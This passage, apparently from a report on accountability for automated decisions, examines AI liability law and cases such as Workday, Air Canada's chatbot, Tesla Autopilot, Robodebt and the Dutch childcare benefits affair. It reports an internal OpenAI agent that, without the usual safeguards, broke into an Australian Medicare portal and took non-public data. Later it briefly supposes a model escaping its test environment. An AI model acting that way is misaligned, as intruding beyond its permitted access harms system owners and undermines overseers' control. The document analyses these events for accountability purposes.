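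Discrimination law covers hiring decisions, and claimants do not always have to prove intent. In a US disparate-impact claim, a rejected applicant must show that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. But an applicant usually knows only her own result, and she would need results for many applicants to show a pattern. People harmed by errors that do not involve bias have no claim of this kind.

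A claimant may also argue that one company acted as another's agent, meaning on its behalf and under its control. The controlling company (the principal) can be liable for what its agent does, and some statutes make the agent liable too. Software cannot be an agent because it is not a legal person, but its supplier might be. The claimant has to show how much of the decision the employer delegated to the supplier, which may be apparent only from contracts and computer logs.

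### The EU's new product liability rules

Injured patients in the EU will soon find it easier to prove their claims. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. Products already on the market stay under the older rules, so two patients injured by similar software could have quite different chances of winning their cases.

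The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The developer of an AI system is considered its manufacturer, and so is a company that sells someone else's system under its own name. A hospital that only uses AI triage software is not considered a manufacturer, so a claim against the hospital would depend on national law.

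A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after sale. A developer that still controls the software through updates cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared later. For physical injuries, these rules close much of the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because an injured patient does not have to find a person who could have predicted the error.

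The claimant still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she proves an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

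The AI Act's duty to make oversight possible could count as one of those safety requirements once it applies. Until then, the patient will probably have to rely on other safety law.

The directive also eases the burden of proof for complex technology. If the patient still faces excessive difficulty in proving her case after seeing the developer's evidence, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. The developer can rebut this presumption, as it can the others. The rule would help patients more in Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced, than in English-style courts, which already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not.

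Under the directive, a mistake by a third party, such as the nurse, does not reduce what the developer owes the injured patient as the manufacturer. The developer would have to pay the patient in full and then try to recover part of the money from the hospital. It could still argue that the software was safe as long as a nurse checked it. That argument is weak if the developer could foresee that busy nurses would accept most rankings, which the research on automation bias makes easy to do.

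The directive's largest gap is that it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not qualify by themselves. Yet these excluded harms are the ones caused by most of the critical decisions that lawmakers worry about, such as dismissing a worker, refusing a loan or stopping a benefit. If the dismissal caused the driver to develop diagnosed depression, he could try to claim for that, but he would have to persuade a court that a performance score lacked the safety he was entitled to expect.

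### What was lost with the AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission also proposed a broader measure, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on someone's fault, including claims for lost money or discrimination where national law allows them. Courts could have ordered developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presumed that a company which refused had breached its duty of care. If a claimant proved a relevant breach, the court could also have presumed, in some circumstances, that the breach led to the system's output. The directive would not have created a new right to compensation.

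The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it foresaw no agreement. The driver loses less than it first appears, because a recital said there was no need to cover harm that followed from a human's assessment if the AI had only given that person information or advice. The parcel company could have pointed to the manager's click and argued that the directive did not apply, as it could with Article 22 of the GDPR. The directive would have done much more for a driver dismissed by the software alone, or for an applicant rejected by the software before a recruiter saw her file.

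Some members of the European Parliament still want new AI liability rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes an interview with one of them, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along a chain of companies. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist groups that usually support the Commission's president are divided. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers, so a better example of the need for a new law would be an AI score that causes someone to lose a job but leaves no visible damage.

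### Workday and the employer's agent

The leading American case on lost job opportunities is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal employment discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, so his lawyers argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

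*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) follows the case against Workday through its many rulings. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024. In July 2024 she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let those based on disparate impact continue. The complaint described software that recommended some candidates and rejected others, so she reasoned that Workday took part in the decision and did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over forty would not be liable, because the employer made the decision.

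One difficulty with this theory is that agents normally work under their principal's control, but employers cannot see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang replies that the law requires only a right of control, even if it is rarely used. An employer can switch features off, overrule a result or end the contract. Chang's reply seems right on this point, since clients also hire lawyers whose judgment they cannot direct in detail.

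The harder cases involve software that only recommends. Under Chang's test, the supplier is an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendation, but not if they treat it as one input among several. This resembles the SCHUFA ruling, in which the court treated a credit score as a decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. Under both, superficial human review increases the supplier's exposure to liability. A supplier may not know how carefully its customers' recruiters review its recommendations, but it often hosts the system and could check how frequently they depart from its rankings. If it advertises that its product cuts screening time by 80%, it can hardly claim to be surprised by superficial review.

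In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over forty can join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. A collective action eases the problem of proof, because lawyers acting for many applicants can demand data that no single applicant would get. In July 2025 the judge extended the action to cover features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought.

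Workday then argued, in January 2026, that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts had held, HR Dive reports. The judge disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately. On 22 June 2026 she rejected most of its challenges to an amended complaint. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that she allowed disability claims to proceed on the theory that software may treat gaps in employment as a stand-in for illness. She also indicated that California's discrimination law may protect applicants in other states if the conduct originated in Workday's California operations. According to the law firm Duane Morris, she held that an agent can be directly liable under that law even if the employer would not be.

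No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Even if the applicants win, employers could still be liable, because they remain responsible for how they hire. Since October 2025, California's regulations have also defined an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a function traditionally exercised by the employer, even through an automated system. By contrast, in an April 2025 executive order, the president directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which leaves such cases mostly to private lawyers.

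### "The AI did it"

Suing the deployer is much simpler when the person harmed dealt directly with the software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. But according to another page on the site, the airline did not give the discount after travel, and it refused to pay.

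In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, held the airline liable for inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts.

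Moffatt had a screenshot and did not need to know why the chatbot was wrong. Moffatt had also reasonably relied on a careless statement, which is one of the situations in which the law compensates for purely financial loss. The driver never saw his score, so he could not have relied on it.

California has since ruled out a version of this defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore covers both developers and deployers.

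AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable, because a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. A developer that may not argue that the system acted on its own can therefore argue that no careful engineer would have expected what it did, which on some facts is nearly the same defense. But this second argument is about the company's conduct, so its lawyers have to explain what it tested and what it knew.

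### Tesla and the inattentive driver

Many AI systems depend on a person to catch their mistakes, and *Benavides v. Tesla* concerns whether a manufacturer is liable when that person plainly fails to do so. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee drove a Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for his dropped phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

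In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee and one-third to Tesla. It valued the harm at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims.

The victims' lawyers argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They did not have to show that Tesla caused McGee's inattention. Florida's two tests for a defect are whether a product is as safe as ordinary consumers expect and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The trial judge's earlier opinion also drew attention to Tesla's marketing, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla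 to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

Tesla has appealed, with support from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator and that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash. The Chamber adds that the three features were not standard at the time, and that braking for objects beside the road could make cars stop for nonexistent threats and get hit from behind. It also argues that holding manufacturers liable for an obvious human error would act as an "innovation tax" and discourage features that save lives.

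The point about the accelerator is serious because a system that the driver has overridden may not have caused the crash. The point about industry custom is weaker. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a Cadillac with a hands-free system that monitored the driver's face and worked only on mapped highways, so two of the three ideas were already on the market. If custom were a complete defence, manufacturers could also avoid liability by all leaving out the same safeguard. The worry about discouraging safety features is more persuasive for the punitive damages, which were almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

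Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced another brief supporting Tesla. The appeal was still pending in August, and no decision seems to have followed. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March, Electrek reports, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

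In the Tempe crash, by contrast, only the safety driver faced criminal charges. A civil jury can divide responsibility, so it could hold both a careless driver and a company whose design made that carelessness more dangerous liable. Developers of other systems that rely on human review may also be liable, even if they warn people to stay alert, when they could have built something that helps people stay alert or limits the damage when they don't.

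### When the developer runs the system itself

In most of these cases, the developer and the deployer can blame each other. OpenAI was both when an AI agent it was running internally broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

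OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but did not notify the agency responsible until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days later. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. An OpenAI executive later apologised to members of parliament.

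Morally, this is an easy case because no customer or reviewer shares the responsibility, but the criminal law fits it badly. The lawyer Blaine Hattie, quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), explained that an offence such as unauthorised access to restricted data requires intention or knowledge. An AI agent has no legal personality and so can have neither. A prosecutor would have to prove the company's own intention or knowledge, which is very hard if the agent did something nobody directed or foresaw. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought the company should be prosecuted anyway, and said it could have prevented the attack by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

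Civil law offers little more. The agency could perhaps claim the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, but without injured patients there is not much to compensate. Even the EU's new directive would probably not apply, because it covers products placed on the market or put into service, and this agent was internal.

Australia may create a new criminal offence for AI developers. In November the government accepted the review's 18 recommendations, one of which was to consider options for reforming the criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a suggested offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the harm, and could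 concentrate on decisions people made, such as letting an agent use the open internet without its usual safeguards. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes the proposal as a world first. Much would depend on what courts accept as reasonable steps in a field where standard practice is still forming.

The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. Legislation is due in 2027. When a reporter asked the prime minister whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

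### Who should pay

Lawmakers who want to make developers pay can argue that a developer needs to fix a fault only once to protect everyone its product affects. The developer also has the test results and usually the money. If a thousand parcel companies use the same software, it makes little sense for each to discover separately that broken scanners lower the scores.

The argument for holding deployers liable is that they control how the system affects people. The parcel company chose the cut-off, the manager's workload and the state of its scanners, and no change to the software would have given the manager more time. Developers add that they cannot police thousands of customers, and that unlimited liability could drive smaller firms and open-source projects out of the market.

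Two bills in the US Senate reflect these opposing arguments. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people and attorneys general could sue a developer for a defective design or a missing warning. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, as long as the developer publishes documents about how the model works and where it fails. Neither bill seems to have passed either chamber.

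In the triage case, the patient would sue the developer under the first bill, but would probably have to sue the doctor or the hospital under the second if the reviewer were a doctor. The RISE Act at least requires developers to disclose a tool's weak points in return, so that doctors can watch for them. But it relies on professionals who have read the documents to catch the errors, and the experiments on human reviewers give little evidence that they will.

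Under Colorado's new law, developers and deployers are each liable only for their own share of the fault, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. This replaces joint and several liability, under which a claimant can collect the whole amount from either company. Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000 for discrimination and finds the developer 70% at fault and the employer 30%. She must collect $70,000 from the developer and $30,000 from the employer. If the developer is bankrupt, she loses the $70,000, whereas under joint and several liability the employer would have had to pay it all.

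Developers in Colorado are also liable only for uses they intended, advertised or agreed to in a contract. This is fair to a developer whose customer uses its product in a bizarre way, but it gives developers a reason to keep contracts vague. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, but ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that individuals can still bring claims under the state's older anti-discrimination law. The rule on sharing fault will probably matter most to individuals in those claims.

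Dividing liability by fault is fairer between the two companies than joint liability, but it is often worse for the injured person, who has to prove what each company contributed to a decision she could not see. The EU's product directive has a more practical rule. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide it among themselves using records they already hold. Extending that rule to deployers and to lost wages would also help the driver. He could sue the parcel company, which he can at least identify, and leave it to pursue the developer.

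### How contracts move the cost

Companies often agree on how to divide losses before anything goes wrong. A software contract commonly caps what the supplier owes its customer, for instance at one year's fees. If the parcel company pays $50,000 a year and loses a $2 million lawsuit because of a fault in the software, this cap would leave it to bear $1.95 million. A contract can also contain an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its more than ten thousand customers, and Chang sees them as the normal way to allocate the risk once the law has made somebody liable.

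According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan's contract makes clients bear the losses caused by its AI agent. The EU directive would not change that, because it does not cover lost money, but no contract can exclude a developer's liability under the directive for physical injuries.

Indemnities are useful when both sides can bargain and the company that takes on the risk can reduce it or insure against it. But a large developer can impose its terms on a small courier firm, and once the firm has agreed to cover every claim, the developer has less reason to pay for better testing. Colorado's law therefore voids contract terms that indemnify a company for its own violations of the statute. Suppliers may respond by raising their prices. The driver is not a party to these contracts, so they cannot take away his claims. But if the courier firm that agreed to bear all the risk goes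 bankrupt, he may have nobody left to collect from.

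## Accountability of governments that automate decisions

Someone whose benefits office wrongly demands repayment cannot apply to a different state the way a fired driver can look for work at another parcel company. The office can often collect the money without going to court, by cutting later payments or taking a tax refund. It also applies the same rule to everyone, so one mistake in the rule can produce hundreds of thousands of false debts.

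A government, unlike a small courier firm, can nearly always afford compensation. Courts, public inquiries, auditors and voters are responsible for making it pay or stop, but all of them are slow. A government can also ask parliament to change the law it broke. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, describes how Australian computers misapplied a rule on dividing earnings between fortnights and made at least 100,000 wrong payments. Australia resolved the matter with a compensation scheme and a retrospective law, which no private employer could enact.

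### Robodebt and the averaging error

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme applied a set of business rules and did not learn from data. The Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported on it in July 2023, described the rules as "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

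Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office's figures came from employers and often covered a whole year. If they did not match what a person had reported, and the person did not explain the difference, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a cleaner earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims benefits in the other 13, when she earns nothing. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 in that fortnight.

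| | Each working fortnight | Each idle fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not claimed | A$200 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$400 |

She reported all her income correctly and owes nothing. Over the 13 fortnights she did not work, the false overpayment comes to A$5,200, and the scheme could add a 10% penalty.

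Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so the errors fell on people with irregular work. An expert report to the inquiry, summarised on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy, singled out students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

### Removing the people who checked

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces much of the inquiry's account of what changed. Compliance officers used to pick about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the most likely overpayments. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to give more precise pay details. The department might demand money only after these steps.

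Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt. The department sent letters telling people to go online and explain the discrepancy, and deliberately left out the compliance team's phone number. Some letters concerned work from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Others went to old addresses. Many people who logged on confirmed the annual income figure because it was correct, without being warned that the system would then average it.

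From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 of these letters a week, which matched the number of files its officers used to review in a year. In its pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404 people.

The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, took the inquiry's basic message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. That is right only if the human does what the old compliance officers did. They caught errors because they had the power to get the missing fortnightly pay figures from the employer. A clerk who approves an averaged figure creates the same false debt as the software, but more slowly. In 2015 the department had run a manual version of the scheme in which staff handled the cases but still relied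 on the employers' totals when people didn't reply.

### Who could have stopped Robodebt

In late 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, agreed to develop the proposal along with the necessary changes to legislation. By early March the draft for cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed, and it did not mention averaging.

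By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. The inquiry thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then, but ministers defended it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an investigation, but the department gave him a new in-house opinion supporting averaging and at first withheld the 2014 opinion. Carney concludes that the Ombudsman failed to scrutinise the scheme's legality.

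A tribunal cancelled individual debts at no cost to the person. But when the department lost at the first level, it did not appeal, which kept those rulings out of public view, and it went on averaging other people's incomes. Carney calculates that only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. With 794,000 false debts, that is roughly 400 cases.

In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one woman's debt unlawful, which led the government to stop raising debts from averages alone. By then the full online system had been running for more than three years, and voters had re-elected the government that May. The 2022 election helped to establish what had happened, because the change of government led to the Royal Commission, but this came long after the harm.

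Carney then considers a scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality. The court could stop Robodebt because the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income. If parliament had authorised averaging income, the cleaner would still have received a bill for money she had needed and properly claimed, but her lawyers would have had much less to argue. Carney doubts that such a scheme would have ended under the old system without a change of government.

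### The money and the officials

By Carney's count, the scheme raised false debts against 526,000 people. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) estimates that about 450,000 were affected. The government had to refund or write off A$1.75 billion. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in an initial class action settlement, which the Federal Court approved in 2021.

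The claimants' lawyers appealed that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigations. On 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average is A$3,800 each. Money cannot remedy the loss suffered by the families of people who died by suicide after receiving notices. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, while those for people who want an individual assessment will start in mid-2028, so someone who got a letter in 2016 may wait twelve years.

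When the government adopted the package containing Robodebt, it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Refunds, write-offs and settlements come to more than A$2.4 billion.

The officials responsible have faced much milder consequences. A public service taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Kathryn Campbell, the former head of the department that ran the scheme, committed 12 of the breaches, including failing to ensure that anyone sought legal advice.

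The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). They included Morrison, for allegedly allowing cabinet to be misled before he became prime minister. In March 2026 the NACC cleared four of the six, including Morrison. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed this as a rejection of the inquiry's key findings about him.

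The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that the other two engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It finds that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials at another department while they prepared the proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because important admissions they had made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial. Powers to compel testimony can therefore help explain a disaster but make it harder to punish anyone for it. The explanation is probably more useful than punishment for stopping the next scheme early, but only if somebody acts on it.

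### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch officials kept people involved in decisions about childcare benefits and still did severe harm. The tax authority paid the benefits in advance and checked entitlement later. For years it applied the law so harshly that parents had to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, if they could not prove they had paid a small part of the cost themselves.

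From 2013 the authority used a learning system to score applications for the risk of error. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that they got no information about why the system had scored an application highly. A reviewer who knows only that a file is suspicious will look for something wrong with it, and under the all-or-nothing rule a missing receipt was enough. Allegheny County's call workers, by contrast, could use their own information to contradict a bad score.

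The software was one of several causes. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency the parents used. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so parents who sued usually lost. The authority also ignored an internal legal warning in 2017.

A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered unprecedented injustice. The government resigned in January 2021, with elections already scheduled for March. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won those elections, and he returned to office.

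The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in April 2022 over a secret list of suspected fraudsters. These fines moved public money from one part of the state to another, whereas fining a company can cost its owners money. The regulator also had the power to order an authority to stop processing data, and such an order would have been far more useful if the regulator had known enough to issue one in 2014.

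The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. It has completed nearly all the full assessments of their cases, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), but many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH, the foundation handling most of these claims, was settling about 300 a month in September and needs to settle at least 675. At the September pace, it would settle about 4,500 of the roughly 10,000 claims it needs to finish by the deadline.

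Parents can instead enter their losses on a government website and may get an offer within a month, about a third of the time SGH takes. Four in five choose SGH, where they can tell someone their story. The finance ministry had hoped more would use the website, but after an office once judged them from a file, parents have an obvious reason to want a person to listen. In October members of parliament complained that they saw no concrete action to speed things up, according to Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

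### Australia's unfinished reforms

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review and with business rules open to independent experts. It also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. Australia still has neither. In July 2026 the government gave its attorney-general the job of developing a framework. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which she describes in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The government is unlikely to support it.

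Another reform went further and created a tribunal that can refer a fault affecting many people to ministers and heads of departments, who must then report publicly on the outcome. This should make it harder for a department to lose one case quietly and repeat the same fault in others. But the tribunal cannot suspend a whole programme, and it cannot identify a pattern until someone brings it a case.

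Carney also doubts that consulting the public beforehand will work for the riskiest schemes. Governments keep large savings measures secret until the budget, and by then ministers have already included the savings in it. He suggests launching these schemes as trials that officials can change after hearing from the people affected. The hardest part would probably be getting the finance department to accept that the savings might shrink.

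### The US rules on high-impact AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for how US federal agencies use "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. This can be true even if a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules just by having someone sign off.

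Agencies must test a high-impact AI system and assess its impact before using it, monitor it afterwards, train its operators and ensure suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

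This power can halt a system early, but the agency exercises it over its own systems. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement if the officer finds that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer works for the agency that wants to use the system, much as Robodebt's lawyers worked for the departments that wanted the savings. The agency must report waivers to the budget office, but an affected person cannot sue to enforce the memorandum.

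The Department of Homeland Security's inventory of AI uses, published in January 2026, listed Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by scanning their faces, as high-impact and already deployed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the two agencies using it, had not finished the impact assessment or the monitoring plans. The agency could argue that it had time, since the deadline for documenting compliance was more than two months away, but officers had been scanning faces since the spring of 2025.

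M-25-21 also probably would not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion in a recital. Lawmakers have good reasons to leave spreadsheets out of AI rules, but the cleaner's false debt came from simple division. For benefits decisions, it would make more sense to choose which systems to cover based on how they can affect people.

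### Algorithm registers

Public registers of government algorithms are meant to let outsiders find faults in them. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, and since 2024 the UK has required central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools. The AI Act will add an EU database of high-risk systems and require public bodies to assess how these systems affect fundamental rights.

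A register can only inform journalists, lawyers or auditors who might stop a harmful system, so its value depends on what officials write in it. Robodebt would have looked harmless if officials had written that the department "compares tax records with reported income". Any casual worker could have seen the problem if the entry had explained that the system divides annual pay into 26 equal fortnightly amounts.

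From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require government bodies to disclose in their privacy policies that they use personal data in significant automated decisions. Carney reads the law as not requiring them to disclose how the systems work. He wants unqualified transparency, including access to the code on request. Officials usually object that fraudsters would learn how to avoid detection. That is a fair reason not to publish the exact indicators in a fraud model, although secrecy also hid the Dutch use of nationality. It does not justify hiding a formula for calculating what someone owes.

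### What due process requires

American courts can use the constitutional right to due process to limit how the state uses algorithms. The best-known case is *State v. Loomis*. In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned his high risk when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could see the scores but not how COMPAS had calculated them, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret.

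The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in 2016. It reasoned that he could check much of the information behind the scores and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain what other factors support the sentence. It also required reports containing the scores to include a warning to judges that the method is secret, that the scores are based on data about groups, and that studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders as riskier than it should.

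These limits share the weakness of the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. A judge influenced by the score can nearly always point to the crime and the defendant's record as well, and may sincerely believe that those factors decided the sentence. The warnings urge caution but don't indicate how far the score is likely to be wrong. A defendant who cannot see the formula has little chance of finding a fault that affects everyone it scores. The court could have barred the use of COMPAS in Wisconsin sentencing, but instead regulated how judges talk about it.

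Houston's school district used secret software to score teachers by their pupils' test results and relied on the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. In 2017, a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no way to check the scores for mistakes. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

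## Why AI workers' warnings often go unprotected

Workers often know about a fault in an automated system years before a court or an inquiry finds it. In 2014, government lawyers doubted that Robodebt was legal, five years before the Federal Court ruled on it. This knowledge prevents harm only if it reaches someone who will act on it, and workers are more likely to pass it on if they can do so without losing their jobs.

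Suppose a tester at an AI company thinks a new model could break out of the closed environment used to test its hacking skills. She can tell her manager, use the company's reporting channel, go to a regulator or talk to a journalist. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at well-known whistleblowers in many industries between 1978 and 2020. Half of them first reported inside their organisation, but more than 80% made their last report outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. The sample contains only famous cases in which the report had some effect, so it cannot show how often ordinary warnings fail.

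### A warning that stayed with the managers

A manager can stop a warning without punishing anyone, by not acting on it. This happened in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, was asked by her superiors for advice on the case of about 300 parents whose payments officials had stopped. In March 2017, days after the highest administrative court had ruled against the authority in the case, she wrote that the authority had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. It did not follow her advice.

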